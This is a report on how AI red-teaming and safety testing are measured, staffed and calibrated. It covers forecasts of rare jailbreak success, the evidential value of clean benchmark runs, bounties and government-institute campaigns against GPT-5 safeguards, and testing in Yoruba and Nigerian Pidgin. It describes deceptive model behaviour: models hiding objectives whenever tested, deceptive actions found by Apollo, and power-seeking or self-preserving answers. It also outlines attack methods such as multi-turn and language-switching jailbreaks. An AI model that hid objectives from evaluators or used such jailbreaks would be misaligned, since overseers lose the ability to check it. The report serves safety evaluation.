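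A harder problem is that testers often share methods. They may have the same training, read the same published jailbreaks or swap tips during the campaign. Suppose colleagues hear about 30 of the one-off findings and each of those is repeated once. There are now 270 findings, with 30 kinds seen once and 50 seen twice. Good-Turing falls to 11% and Chao1 to 129, although nobody has discovered a new kind or ruled one out. Both figures also leave out any kind of failure that the shared methods could never reach. They describe what this team would find if it carried on in the same way, and a team with other languages or another profession might start finding new kinds on its first day. (A scheme that pays only for the first report of each flaw has the reverse effect, since testers have no reason to submit duplicates.)

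Developers are also likely to check the estimate as they go and stop when it looks low, so they will sometimes stop on a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer looks. The calculation works like a series of bets that the next session will not reveal a new kind of failure. A gambler making these bets is unlikely to win much while new kinds are still common, so large winnings are evidence that new kinds have become rare.

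Li and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the next session had less than a 10% chance of revealing a new kind of failure. That is a lot of testing for a modest assurance, and stricter thresholds require more. The guarantee also holds only if the sessions come from real use, or from a mixture that differs from real use in a way the tester knows exactly. A developer can come close to this by replaying past user requests, but expert red-teamers can't, because nobody knows how much more often they try a given attack than the public does.

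### Forecasting failures from near misses

All of these methods count failures, so they provide little information when a test finds none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses near misses instead. A language model's answers vary between attempts, so it may refuse a request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, call the chance that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it by repeating the request, or sometimes calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. The highest elicitation probabilities among the tested requests indicate how close the model came to failing.

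The forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every request in the test.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of requests that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in use. Among n requests, the highest score should be about −(log n + b)/a.

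For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests works once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶) and the worst of 1,000 works once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it kept shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 10,000 would work about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A developer could predict these rates from a test in which the model never failed.

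The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict floods larger than any on record. The highest values in large samples tend to follow one of three patterns, and one of them, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues argue informally that language models should follow that pattern, but their main evidence is how accurate the forecasts were.

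They tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written requests for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, because a minority of forecasts were far off. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

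In most of these tests, "failure" meant producing one particular sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, and their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

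Developers can also use the same scores to find risks that appear only across many requests. If 100,000 people each send a request with a one in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets it. A developer that looked only for reliable jailbreaks would miss this risk.

These tests extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating by six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work over that range, but they couldn't check it. They also assumed that test requests and real requests come from the same source and that attackers don't adapt to the model. The second assumption is a poor fit for determined attackers.

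In the main follow-up, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found a serious weakness even without adaptive attackers. They applied the forecast to real chatbot prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

They explain that the worst failures may come from a rare kind of request that the test doesn't include. They demonstrated this with a game in which a model has to keep a password secret. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The scores of ordinary attacks lay on a neat line, but that line couldn't be used to predict the scores of the optimised ones. Similarly, testing a thousand mediocre jailbreaks in English may reveal very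 little about how well a good one would work in another language.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to fine-tune the model until its worst failures fall on the line. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made the worst leaks much less likely. But the largest model they trained, at 8 billion parameters, was far smaller than a frontier model. The training data also included the rare attacks, so the technique can't make a forecast account for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

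Other researchers have worked on measuring elicitation probabilities with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweighting the results to fit the original. This gave estimates of probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples, where ordinary sampling would most likely find no harmful answer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents another such method and suggests using its estimates in Jones and colleagues' forecasts. Better measurements would reduce the noise in the line, but they only cover requests that the testers already have.

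### What a clean result can prove

Kaur's paper is partly a defence of safety benchmarks against critics who consider them close to worthless. It asks how far a clean result should shift someone's belief between two possibilities: that a model's harm rate is some worrying value p, or that it is only half that. After n clean trials, the odds in favour of the higher rate should be multiplied by

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

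If the worrying rate is 1%, a clean run on AdvBench's 520 prompts multiplies the odds by 0.07, so someone who began at 50% should end at about 7%. If the worrying rate is 0.1%, the multiplier is 0.77 and the same person should end at 44%. The table shows how many clean, independent prompts Kaur calculates are needed to meet several standards of evidence.

| Standard of evidence | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
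|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the higher rate halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Less than a 5% chance of a clean run at this rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right standard depends on the stakes. If a regulator starts at even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, it needs the hundredfold shift in the last row. The largest of the eight benchmarks that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is enough to produce that shift for a harm rate of 1% but not 0.1%.

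Kaur then argues that for harms that are rare enough, no feasible benchmark can give useful reassurance. With a ceiling of 100,000 prompts, that applies to harms rarer than about one in 72,000. The ceiling is an assumption, and a developer with enough computing power could exceed it. Comparing the worrying rate with zero instead of half that rate would also roughly halve the numbers in the table. Neither change helps much with the rarest harms, because each tenfold drop in the harm rate still requires ten times as many prompts.

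Another of Kaur's claims is more misleading. For common harms, Kaur describes a clean result as stronger evidence than a single failure, and calculates that it is 1.4 times as strong with 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%. The comparison shows only that a clean run is more reassuring than one failure. It doesn't show that a clean run could outweigh a discovered failure, as the wording suggests, because both results are evidence for a lower harm rate. At a rate of 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five failures, and at 0.5% between two and three, so a single failure is fewer than either rate predicts. It cuts the odds of the higher rate about sevenfold, while a clean run cuts them about fourteenfold.

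Kaur acknowledges this later in the paper. With 520 prompts, a single failure is evidence of danger but weaker evidence than a clean run is of safety only when the worrying rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. In that range, a clean run at most halves the odds of danger. The comparison also covers only how often a model fails. If the question is whether the model can give working instructions for a weapon at all, one reproducible success shows that it can, regardless of how many times it refuses.

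An expert red team's failure to break a model is stronger evidence of safety when the team breaks unsafe models much more often than acceptable ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%. If the team instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, its failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A high success rate therefore doesn't by itself make a red team's clean result convincing.

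To find the real rates, a developer would have to test its red team on models it already knows to be dangerous and on others it knows to be acceptable. Kaur says that laboratories often build models they know to be dangerous but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. The rate for acceptable models is harder to measure because someone has to establish that a model is acceptable without relying on the same test. Measuring either rate takes a lot of expert time. At Anthropic's estimate of 100 hours or more for each domain, ten practice campaigns would take at least 1,000 expert hours, though the results might apply to several later releases if the team and its methods stayed much the same.

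### The audit gap

Some safety claims concern what a model would do in circumstances that testers can't reproduce. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that governments increasingly ask for evidence of such claims, for example that a model has no hidden objectives. They define the "audit gap" as the difference between the access needed to check such a claim and the access that independent inspectors normally get. In their assessment, California's SB-53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, has a gap that current access can't close, while Singapore's AI Verify testing scheme comes closest to having none, because ordinary tests can check most of its claims.

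Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests, in which evaluators see only what a model does, can show that a model has a capability or measure its bias. They object to using these tests to claim that something is absent. A model that hides an objective whenever it is tested produces the same results as a model that never had one. In Kaur's terms, both are equally likely to produce a clean result, so Λ is exactly 1 however many tests are run.

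This is decisive only if the model hides its objective perfectly. It would have to recognise every test (the problem of evaluation awareness) and never reveal the objective by mistake. A model that slipped occasionally would give testers some evidence, and a varied set of tests might catch it. But if it slipped only once in 100,000 tests, the last column of the table would apply. "Cannot verify" is too strong as a general rule, although it may be true in practice of the most capable models. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their view if evaluators began routinely catching hidden objectives from behaviour alone before release.

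Their survey of 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents is weaker support, because they had to judge how much access inspectors should be able to get, and they checked only four of the documents against the original text. Their claim that the gap is widening, which they describe as qualitative, depends on the survey, but the logical argument does not.

Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. One technique is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Evaluators need access to the model's internals to use probes, and a developer could train a model to pass them without making it safer. Seth and Sankarapu therefore want inspectors to combine probes with two other kinds of internal evidence. They would start with a voluntary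 pilot on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, because the secure computing it requires isn't yet practical for the largest models. They think governments should ask developers to prove less if independent inspectors can't reproduce the results.

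## Who does the testing, and how many people it takes

A developer planning a testing programme has to decide who will do the testing and how much of their time to use. It can use its own staff, hire specialists on short contracts, invite independent organisations and government institutes, or offer prizes to the public.

OpenAI drew on all of these for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports more than 400 external testers and experts, about four times as many as worked on GPT-4o a year earlier. The GPT-5 group worked more than 5,000 hours in total, which is about two and a half years of full-time work for one person, or 12 to 13 hours per tester.

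### In-house teams

A company's own testers can start long before outsiders get access, and they can take a finding straight to the engineers who have to fix it. Microsoft has one of the larger teams. More than 70 of its security and safety specialists spent several weeks testing successive versions of GPT-5's reasoning model, and used software to run almost a million hostile conversations across 18 areas of harm. According to OpenAI, they found that the model resisted generic jailbreaks but sometimes gave way to laborious attacks tailored over several turns. They also found that it had room to improve at recognising users in mental distress. Microsoft was an outsider here, but it had a financial interest in the model because it invests in OpenAI and sells products built on OpenAI's models.

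Few companies can spare 70 specialists. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. Of the 13 who gave a team size, ten reported teams of ten people or fewer. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience.

Eleven interviewees described testing that began after the developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes began just before release. A serious finding that late means an expensive redesign and a missed launch date. One tester recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of an exercise, that the red team should let the defenders win. Another's team got into the back end of a weather-forecasting system and found a flaw that the defenders couldn't fix. Managers, who had considered using some of the team's earlier results in advertising, then ordered the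 team to stop.

Other teams had too narrow a task. A government project gave one outside expert a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and asked him to check whether a chatbot would repeat them. This test can't find harmful answers that contain none of those terms. An engineer at an e-commerce company said her employer aimed to be the second-least compliant firm in the industry because it expected regulators to pursue only the worst.

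Working closely with developers can also narrow what testers look for. One interviewee said that red-teamers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to look for flaws in the training, where the defenders expected them to look. Testers' rank matters too. In one exercise, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most employers offered no formal psychological support. One woman said that managers had gradually assigned the testing of AI-generated pornography to women, whom they thought less likely to quit.

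Ren and colleagues recruited their interviewees in one country through professional networks and personal introductions, so their study can't show how common these problems are and provides little direct evidence about frontier developers in the United States. But any company with a launch date has a reason to dislike late findings. The researchers recommend starting red-teaming during design and drawing on research into how people use the product. Starting early would make findings easier to act on, though the testers would still answer to managers who want to release the product.

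### Contracted specialists

Before 2023, OpenAI mostly recruited new outside experts for each major release. In 2023, it invited applications to a Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of people it could call on for any project. The fields it listed ranged from chemistry and child safety to finance and linguistics. Applicants didn't need experience with AI, but OpenAI looked for demonstrated expertise, fluency in more than one language and no conflicts of interest. It paid members for their time on each project and had them sign non-disclosure agreements.

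Members could give as little as five hours a year. This lets a practising doctor or lawyer take part without leaving their job, so the developer gets up-to-date professional knowledge. But a hundred members working ten hours each would provide only 1,000 hours a year, enough to cover ten risk areas once at Anthropic's estimate of 100 hours per area. Someone with five hours also has little time to learn how a model behaves.

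Developers can recruit testers for their knowledge of the subject rather than of AI. For one GPT-5 campaign, OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security to test how useful the model would be for planning a violent attack. Each message went to both GPT-5's reasoning model and its predecessor, o3, and the testers rated the two answers without knowing which model had written which. They judged GPT-5 safer 65% of the time (95% interval 63.7% to 66.5%). The interval is narrow because there were many ratings, but they came from only 25 people, and another 25 might have judged differently. The comparison also doesn't measure whether either model was safe enough.

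In another campaign, 19 people with doctorates in biology spent ten days looking for jailbreaks that would get a model to help with biological weapons. About half had tested OpenAI's models before, and OpenAI chose the rest for their skill in computational biology. Together they worked about 380 hours and reported 46 possible jailbreaks, about one for every eight hours of work. OpenAI judged that only three of the 46 contained specific information of practical use to someone developing a weapon, or one for about every 127 hours. OpenAI also said its monitoring system would have blocked all three.

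That campaign needed biological expertise both to produce the results and to sort them. Most of the 46 reports included some forbidden content, and a reviewer without a scientific background could easily have rated them all as serious.

Contracts also limit what the public learns. The developer chooses the experts, pays them, decides which findings count and writes the published account. If a tester thinks the account is too generous, a non-disclosure agreement may prevent them from saying so.

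### Independent evaluators and government institutes

An independent organisation can test several developers' models with the same methods and compare the results over time. METR spent three weeks testing whether GPT-5 could act dangerously on its own. It estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, up from 1 hour 30 minutes for o3, and concluded that the model was unlikely to be able to sabotage AI research or survive independently of its developers. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, ran 26 evaluations and found deceptive actions in about 4% of GPT-5's attempts, compared with 8% of o3's.

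Neither organisation depended on OpenAI's staff to run the tests, but METR depended on the company for information. For example, its conclusions assumed that OpenAI had not trained the model to hide its reasoning, and it took OpenAI's word for this. METR said the information made it much more confident than it had been in its earlier pre-release evaluations. It also pointed out that if it had found a serious danger, the best time to act would already have passed, because the model could have caused harm inside the company before METR saw it. Outside evaluators can therefore arrive too late for much the same reason as the teams that Ren and colleagues studied.

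Government institutes sometimes get more access than private groups. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, details of its monitoring system, its biological content rules and the reasoning of the models that enforce them. The institute then found several jailbreaks that got past the model's trained refusals, including one that also got past every other layer of protection. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 80 hours over one week testing the same defences. It found partial weaknesses and a possible way through all the layers, but that method badly degraded the model's answers. The institute's inside information may explain much of the difference, so the results aren't a fair comparison of the two teams' skill. OpenAI said it was patching the institute's jailbreak that passed every layer, and that anyone developing it in practice would have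 set off many alarms and eventually lost their account.

In another success in April 2026, the institute needed six hours of expert effort to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had provided, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, but the institute couldn't confirm that the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration error. OpenAI's own external campaigns found that the final configuration blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. That is useful evidence about known attacks, but it can't replace another attempt by the people who broke the earlier version.

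Governments can also employ people with security clearance. Some questions about nuclear weapons or state hacking depend on classified material, and a company can't lawfully show it to an uncleared contractor, or sometimes to its own staff. Cleared testers can recognise an answer that comes too close to a secret, but they may be unable to tell the developer exactly what was wrong with it. Vetting can take months, so a developer can't wait until a model is finished to arrange it.

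Pay limits how many people the institutes can hire. In job advertisements from 2025, the UK institute said it had more than 100 technical staff and offered salaries of £65,000 to £145,000 for technical roles. That is generous for the civil service, but leading AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times as much. The institute also has to divide its technical staff between testing for many developers and its own research.

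### Bounties, competitions and public exercises

A prize can attract people a developer would never think to hire. The organiser decides which behaviours count as a success and who may enter. Participants send in their conversations, and software or human judges check whether each one meets the standard. Reviewers then group entries that use the same method. The organiser pays for the first or best example of each method and passes the finding to the engineers.

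The best-known early exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Humane Intelligence, one of the organisers, reported that 2,244 people tested eight language models and produced more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics. Participants worked in 50-minute sessions and earned points for completing set challenges. If each person took one session, that amounts to about 1,900 hours of testing. People can get a false statement or a biased answer out of a chatbot in 50 minutes, but they can rarely develop a new method of attack in that time.

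Later competitions lasted longer and offered money. Gray Swan, a security company, runs an online arena where people attack AI models for prizes. In spring 2025, it and the UK institute held a month-long challenge to attack AI agents that use tools, with a prize fund of $171,800. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents, and that more than 60,000 attacks caused an agent to break its rules. The organisers turned successful attacks into a reusable benchmark, which Gray Swan later ran on GPT-5.

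The arena also tested GPT-5's protections against requests for help with biological weapons. Participants made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality reports, a success rate of 0.98%. Reviewers sorted these reports into only six groups by method, and OpenAI examined ten examples from each. Its monitoring system would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two were grading errors.

At 15 minutes a report, grouping cuts expert reading time from about 69 hours for all 277 reports to 15 hours for 60. But if reviewers choose ten variants at random from a large group and the system blocks all ten, up to 26% of the group could still get through, with 95% confidence. For a dangerous method, reviewers would need to examine many more variants or try to create one that gets through.

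Bounties usually set a harder target. Anthropic invited people to attack a system designed to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on ten forbidden questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding one. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a later version to the public for about a week. Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The first version had refused far too many harmless requests, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

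OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5's biological safeguards, and accepted only vetted applicants who signed a non-disclosure agreement. It also relies on its bounty programme to catch jailbreaks that people discover after release. A large prize for one winner is cheap for the company, but it may not attract the best people. A specialist who spends 40 hours for a 5% chance of winning would earn about $31 an hour on average. Someone with a good professional income would be doing it mainly out of interest or for the reputation.

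Few people in a crowd can judge risks that depend on secret knowledge or laboratory skill. The organiser can't publish a detailed marking scheme, because it would reveal what a correct answer looks like. Participants compete for specified prizes, so they have little reason to report an unexpected harm that scores no points.

### Recent campaigns compared

The table lists campaigns from OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. "Not given" means that the card doesn't state the figure.

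| Model and testers | People | Time or attempts | Risk area | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, all external testers | More than 400 | More than 5,000 hours | Many | See the rows below |
| GPT-5, security specialists | 25 | Not given | Violent attacks | Judged safer than o3 65% of the time |
| GPT-5, biology PhDs | 19 | About 380 hours over 10 days | Biological weapons | 46 reports, 3 of practical use |
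| GPT-5, two outside groups | Not given | Two weeks | Hostile instructions hidden in web pages and other content | 47 findings, 10 of them notable |
| GPT-5, Microsoft | More than 70 | Several weeks | 18 areas | As safe as o3 or safer in most critical areas |
| GPT-5, METR | Not given | Three weeks | Autonomy | Serious danger unlikely |
| GPT-5, FAR.AI | Not given | 80 hours over one week | Biological safeguards | Partial weaknesses, no high-quality full bypass |
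| GPT-5, Gray Swan arena | Not given | 28,367 attempts | Biological safeguards | 277 reports in 6 groups |
| GPT-5, UK institute | Not given | Not given | Biological and cyber risks | One jailbreak past every layer |
| GPT-5.5, UK institute | Not given | Six hours to develop the attack | Cyber safeguards | Universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5, contracted experts | Not given | Not given | Cyber safeguards | Final version blocked all verified serious jailbreaks |
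| GPT-5.5, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Not given | Not given | Cyber capability | Experts saw a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex |

Without the number of testers and the hours they worked, it is hard to judge how thorough the testing was. If a campaign finds nothing, three people may have tried for a day or thirty for a month. OpenAI gave both totals for GPT-5, but its system card for GPT-5.5, eight months later, gives neither for its contracted campaigns. Developers could publish both figures without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

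### Can more testers replace better ones?

Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that even a developer with enough money cannot keep up with faster releases by hiring proportionally more people for the most difficult work, because very few people can do it. They discuss the people who write benchmark questions, but much of their reasoning also applies to red-teaming.

The argument starts with how much a question reveals about the differences between models. A question that every leading model answers correctly reveals nothing, and neither does one that they all get wrong. Esposito and Zhang express this as

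d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

Here d is how well the question distinguishes between models, θ is its difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is highest when θ equals c and falls as the gap between them grows. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the question has leaked into training data or developers have optimised for it. As models improve, c rises, the older questions become too easy, and people have to write new ones with difficulty close to the new c.

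Esposito and Zhang then assume that each increase in difficulty costs more than the last, because a good author needs deep knowledge of a field, judgement about cases that no rule covers, familiarity with the ways AI systems fail, and skill in designing tests. Many people have one of these, but few have all four. Esposito and Zhang call this group the "evaluative 1%", and claim that ten thousand less expert people can't replace a hundred of its members, because the larger group would mostly produce more questions that the models can already answer.

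The paper's only data are on pay. They come from micro1, a company that hires professionals to train and evaluate AI, and cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, these people earned 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. The hardest tasks included novel legal questions and medical cases with unusual symptoms.

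Higher pay for harder work is consistent with scarcity but falls well short of proving the main claim. The data don't show how good anyone's questions were, or what happened when a company used many ordinary experts instead of a few outstanding ones. The 1% is a figure of speech, and the steeply rising cost is an assumption. Esposito and Zhang list the link between evaluators' credentials and the difficulty of their questions as an open problem. The premiums also look modest for the severe shortage claimed. Workers with the rarest credentials and hardest tasks earned 35 to 50% more than in their main jobs, which a frontier developer could easily afford.

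Red-teaming results suggest that the number of attempts is a poor measure of a campaign's strength. The Gray Swan participants made more than 28,000 attempts and found six distinct methods, none of which would have got past OpenAI's monitoring system in the examples it checked. The UK institute found a way through all of GPT-5's layers, and developed its attack on GPT-5.5 in only six hours. These teams had different access and sometimes different targets, so it's unclear how much of the gap was due to skill.

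Credentials are a poor measure as well. OpenAI asked 19 scientists, all with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience, to find errors in published laboratory procedures. The median scientist got 42% right, while the group's consensus answers scored 54%. Pooling their judgement helped, but it can't give a group of generalists a specialist's knowledge of a particular virus. A developer takes a considerable risk if it relies on one biologist to decide whether a model's answer is dangerous.

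The claim is also much weaker for broad coverage than for difficult problems. A brilliant virologist won't notice that a chatbot insults people from a region she has never visited, but dozens of less specialised testers might. Esposito and Zhang accept that numbers matter for broad coverage. A developer needs both kinds of tester, but it can find less specialised testers within weeks, while training a new virologist takes about a decade.

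In the short run, more money can still increase the supply of expert testing by persuading existing specialists to give more of their time. Testing each of GPT-4's 12 risk areas for 100 hours would take 240 people working five hours each, but only 12 people working two and a half weeks each. The smaller group would also learn how the model tends to behave and need less supervision. But most of these specialists already do important work at universities, hospitals and government laboratories, and two developers releasing models in the same month may want the same 12 people.

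### Testers for scarce languages

Testers can also be scarce for languages that tens of millions of people speak. Yoruba has about 42 million speakers in West Africa, and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that mixes English with local languages, is the most widely used everyday language in Nigeria. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, tested six models in both languages and in English. They wrote or adapted 400 harmful requests, 100 each on hate speech, dangerous instructions, political manipulation and cultural stereotypes. More than half were new, because existing collections did not cover Nigerian institutions, ethnic tensions or locally available materials.

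Two native speakers per language rated a sample of 2,160 answers. They recorded whether each answer was harmful, whether it was helpful and whether the model had understood the request. The last rating was essential because a model may give few harmful answers only because it doesn't understand the requests. Qwen3 32B gave harmful answers to only 1% of the Yoruba requests, compared with 13% in English, but it understood only 8% of the Yoruba requests. Some models repeated the request word for word or produced unrelated stock phrases.

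Other models understood enough to give harmful answers. GPT-4o Mini refused 47% of the English requests but only 1% of the Yoruba ones, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 18% to 41%. Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better, with high comprehension and slightly lower rates of harm in Yoruba and Pidgin than in English. These models were small or old by the time the study appeared, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. But a developer that counts only harmful answers may still mistake incomprehension for safety, and then see the harm appear when a later model learns the language.

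Qualified Yoruba speakers were so hard to find that Anyanwu and colleagues used machine translation and had a linguist correct it. Each language had only two raters, so the researchers had to settle disagreements themselves. They also considered automated graders too unreliable to replace the raters, because a model that performs poorly in Yoruba can't judge whether a Yoruba answer is harmful.

Rating the answers takes relatively few hours. At two minutes an answer, one person could rate a model's replies to all 400 requests in about 13 hours. GPT-4o's external testers spoke 45 languages between them. Two raters for each of 45 languages would need about 1,200 hours in total, less than a quarter of the external testing time for GPT-5. Finding 90 suitable people is harder, because each needs to know the language and the local politics, recognise a dangerous instruction, and be willing to read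 hundreds of hateful messages about people like themselves.

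## Training evaluators and keeping their judgements consistent

Virologists who join a testing campaign may never have tried to jailbreak a model, and skilled jailbreakers may be unable to tell whether an answer would work in a laboratory, so each has to learn part of the other's job. Evaluators also need to score answers the same way. Otherwise, a difference in scores between two models, or between English and Yoruba, may only reflect who did the scoring.

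### What new testers have to learn

Domain experts have to learn that a model will often answer a request it has refused if they ask in a different way. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or use collections of hostile prompts. One explained that a model may refuse a direct request for bomb-making instructions and then provide them in a longer conversation that hides the purpose. Another had found that switching languages within a sentence was an effective attack. Even so, 19 of the 22 worked mainly on single messages.

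Experts also need practice in getting the best results from a model, by giving it context and images, asking it to check its answers and trying again when it fails. A short course may not be enough. In Hong and colleagues' trial, two-fifths of the participants who had access to a model never gave it a picture of their work, even after four hours of training. A tester who also left out pictures would underestimate what the model could do for a more skilled user.

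AI specialists have to learn which model outputs would be dangerous in practice. In interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, one participant said that jailbreaks often look worse than they are, because a model may answer a question about explosives with instructions that are wrong or invented. Another said that only professionals could judge the accuracy of an answer about making poison gas. But none of the 22 participants had worked with experts from outside computing on red-teaming. Most were academics, including 15 PhD students, and only three came from industry, so frontier developers may involve such experts more often.

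A specialist in language models can't learn virology in a few weeks, but they can learn which information is already in textbooks, which steps beginners usually fail at and when to ask a virologist. In Anthropic's biology pilot, subject experts worked with people who knew language models, and both groups probably learned some of this as they worked.

### Courses and certificates

Several organisations now offer formal training. OffSec's *AI-300*, a course for security professionals, has 50 to 100 hours of material and costs from $1,749. Students practise attacking language models, groups of AI agents and systems that look up documents before they answer. They must pass a 24-hour practical exam to earn the certificate. Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming* certificate also has an exam, and candidates can prepare with a six-week live course on subjects from basic threat modelling to advanced attacks.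 Both mostly teach people how to break AI systems, so they would help a chemist more than they would help a security engineer who has to judge chemistry.

The AI Evaluation Programme is a 150-hour course for about 40 people that combines technical training with policy and governance. It ran online from February 2026 and ended with a week in Valencia in May. Small teams of students carried out an original evaluation under expert mentors, which is closer to an apprenticeship than anything in the other courses. The organisers cite a shortage of evaluation experts at safety institutes and leading laboratories, and hope the programme will lead to the first master's degree in the field.

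Nobody appears to have published evidence that graduates of these courses find more flaws, or more serious ones, than other testers. A practical exam shows that a candidate can break the systems in the exam, but she may have been able to do that before she enrolled. A developer could test the effect of a course fairly cheaply by randomly choosing half of its new recruits to take it, then giving all of them the same model with known weaknesses and counting how many each group finds.

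### How calibration works

Even well-trained reviewers disagree about awkward cases. Interviewees in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study described answers that began with a refusal but then gave the harmful information. Two interviewees were unsure whether a model that reproduced song lyrics had broken copyright law. Another couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked.

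Calibration is the process of getting reviewers to handle such cases alike. It usually involves five steps:

1. **Share examples.** Everyone reads the same small set of answers, which includes clear cases and borderline ones.
2. **Write a scoring guide.** The guide defines each score and settles the awkward cases. For laboratory instructions, it might give 0 for a refusal, 1 for general textbook information, 2 for specific instructions with an error that would ruin the experiment, and 3 for specific instructions that would work. It might also tell reviewers to score the most harmful part of an answer, so that a refusal followed by working instructions gets a 3.
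3. **Score twice.** Two reviewers score the same answers without seeing each other's scores.
4. **Discuss the differences.** A reviewer may have missed a sentence, the guide may be unclear, or one reviewer may know something the other doesn't. Only the second of these calls for a change to the guide.
5. **Rescore.** The reviewers apply the revised guide to new answers and correct any old scores that the changes affect. If they measured agreement only on the answers they had just discussed, they might simply remember what they had decided.

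*Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar process. Three researchers discussed a four-level scale of harm, expanded its definitions and chose examples, then independently scored a sample of 1,000 answers to programming requests. They agreed almost perfectly. Most disagreements arose because someone missed a brief warning in a long answer, or because the line between a harmless answer and a refusal was unclear. Outside experts would probably find it harder to score consistently, since they would not have expanded the definitions themselves.

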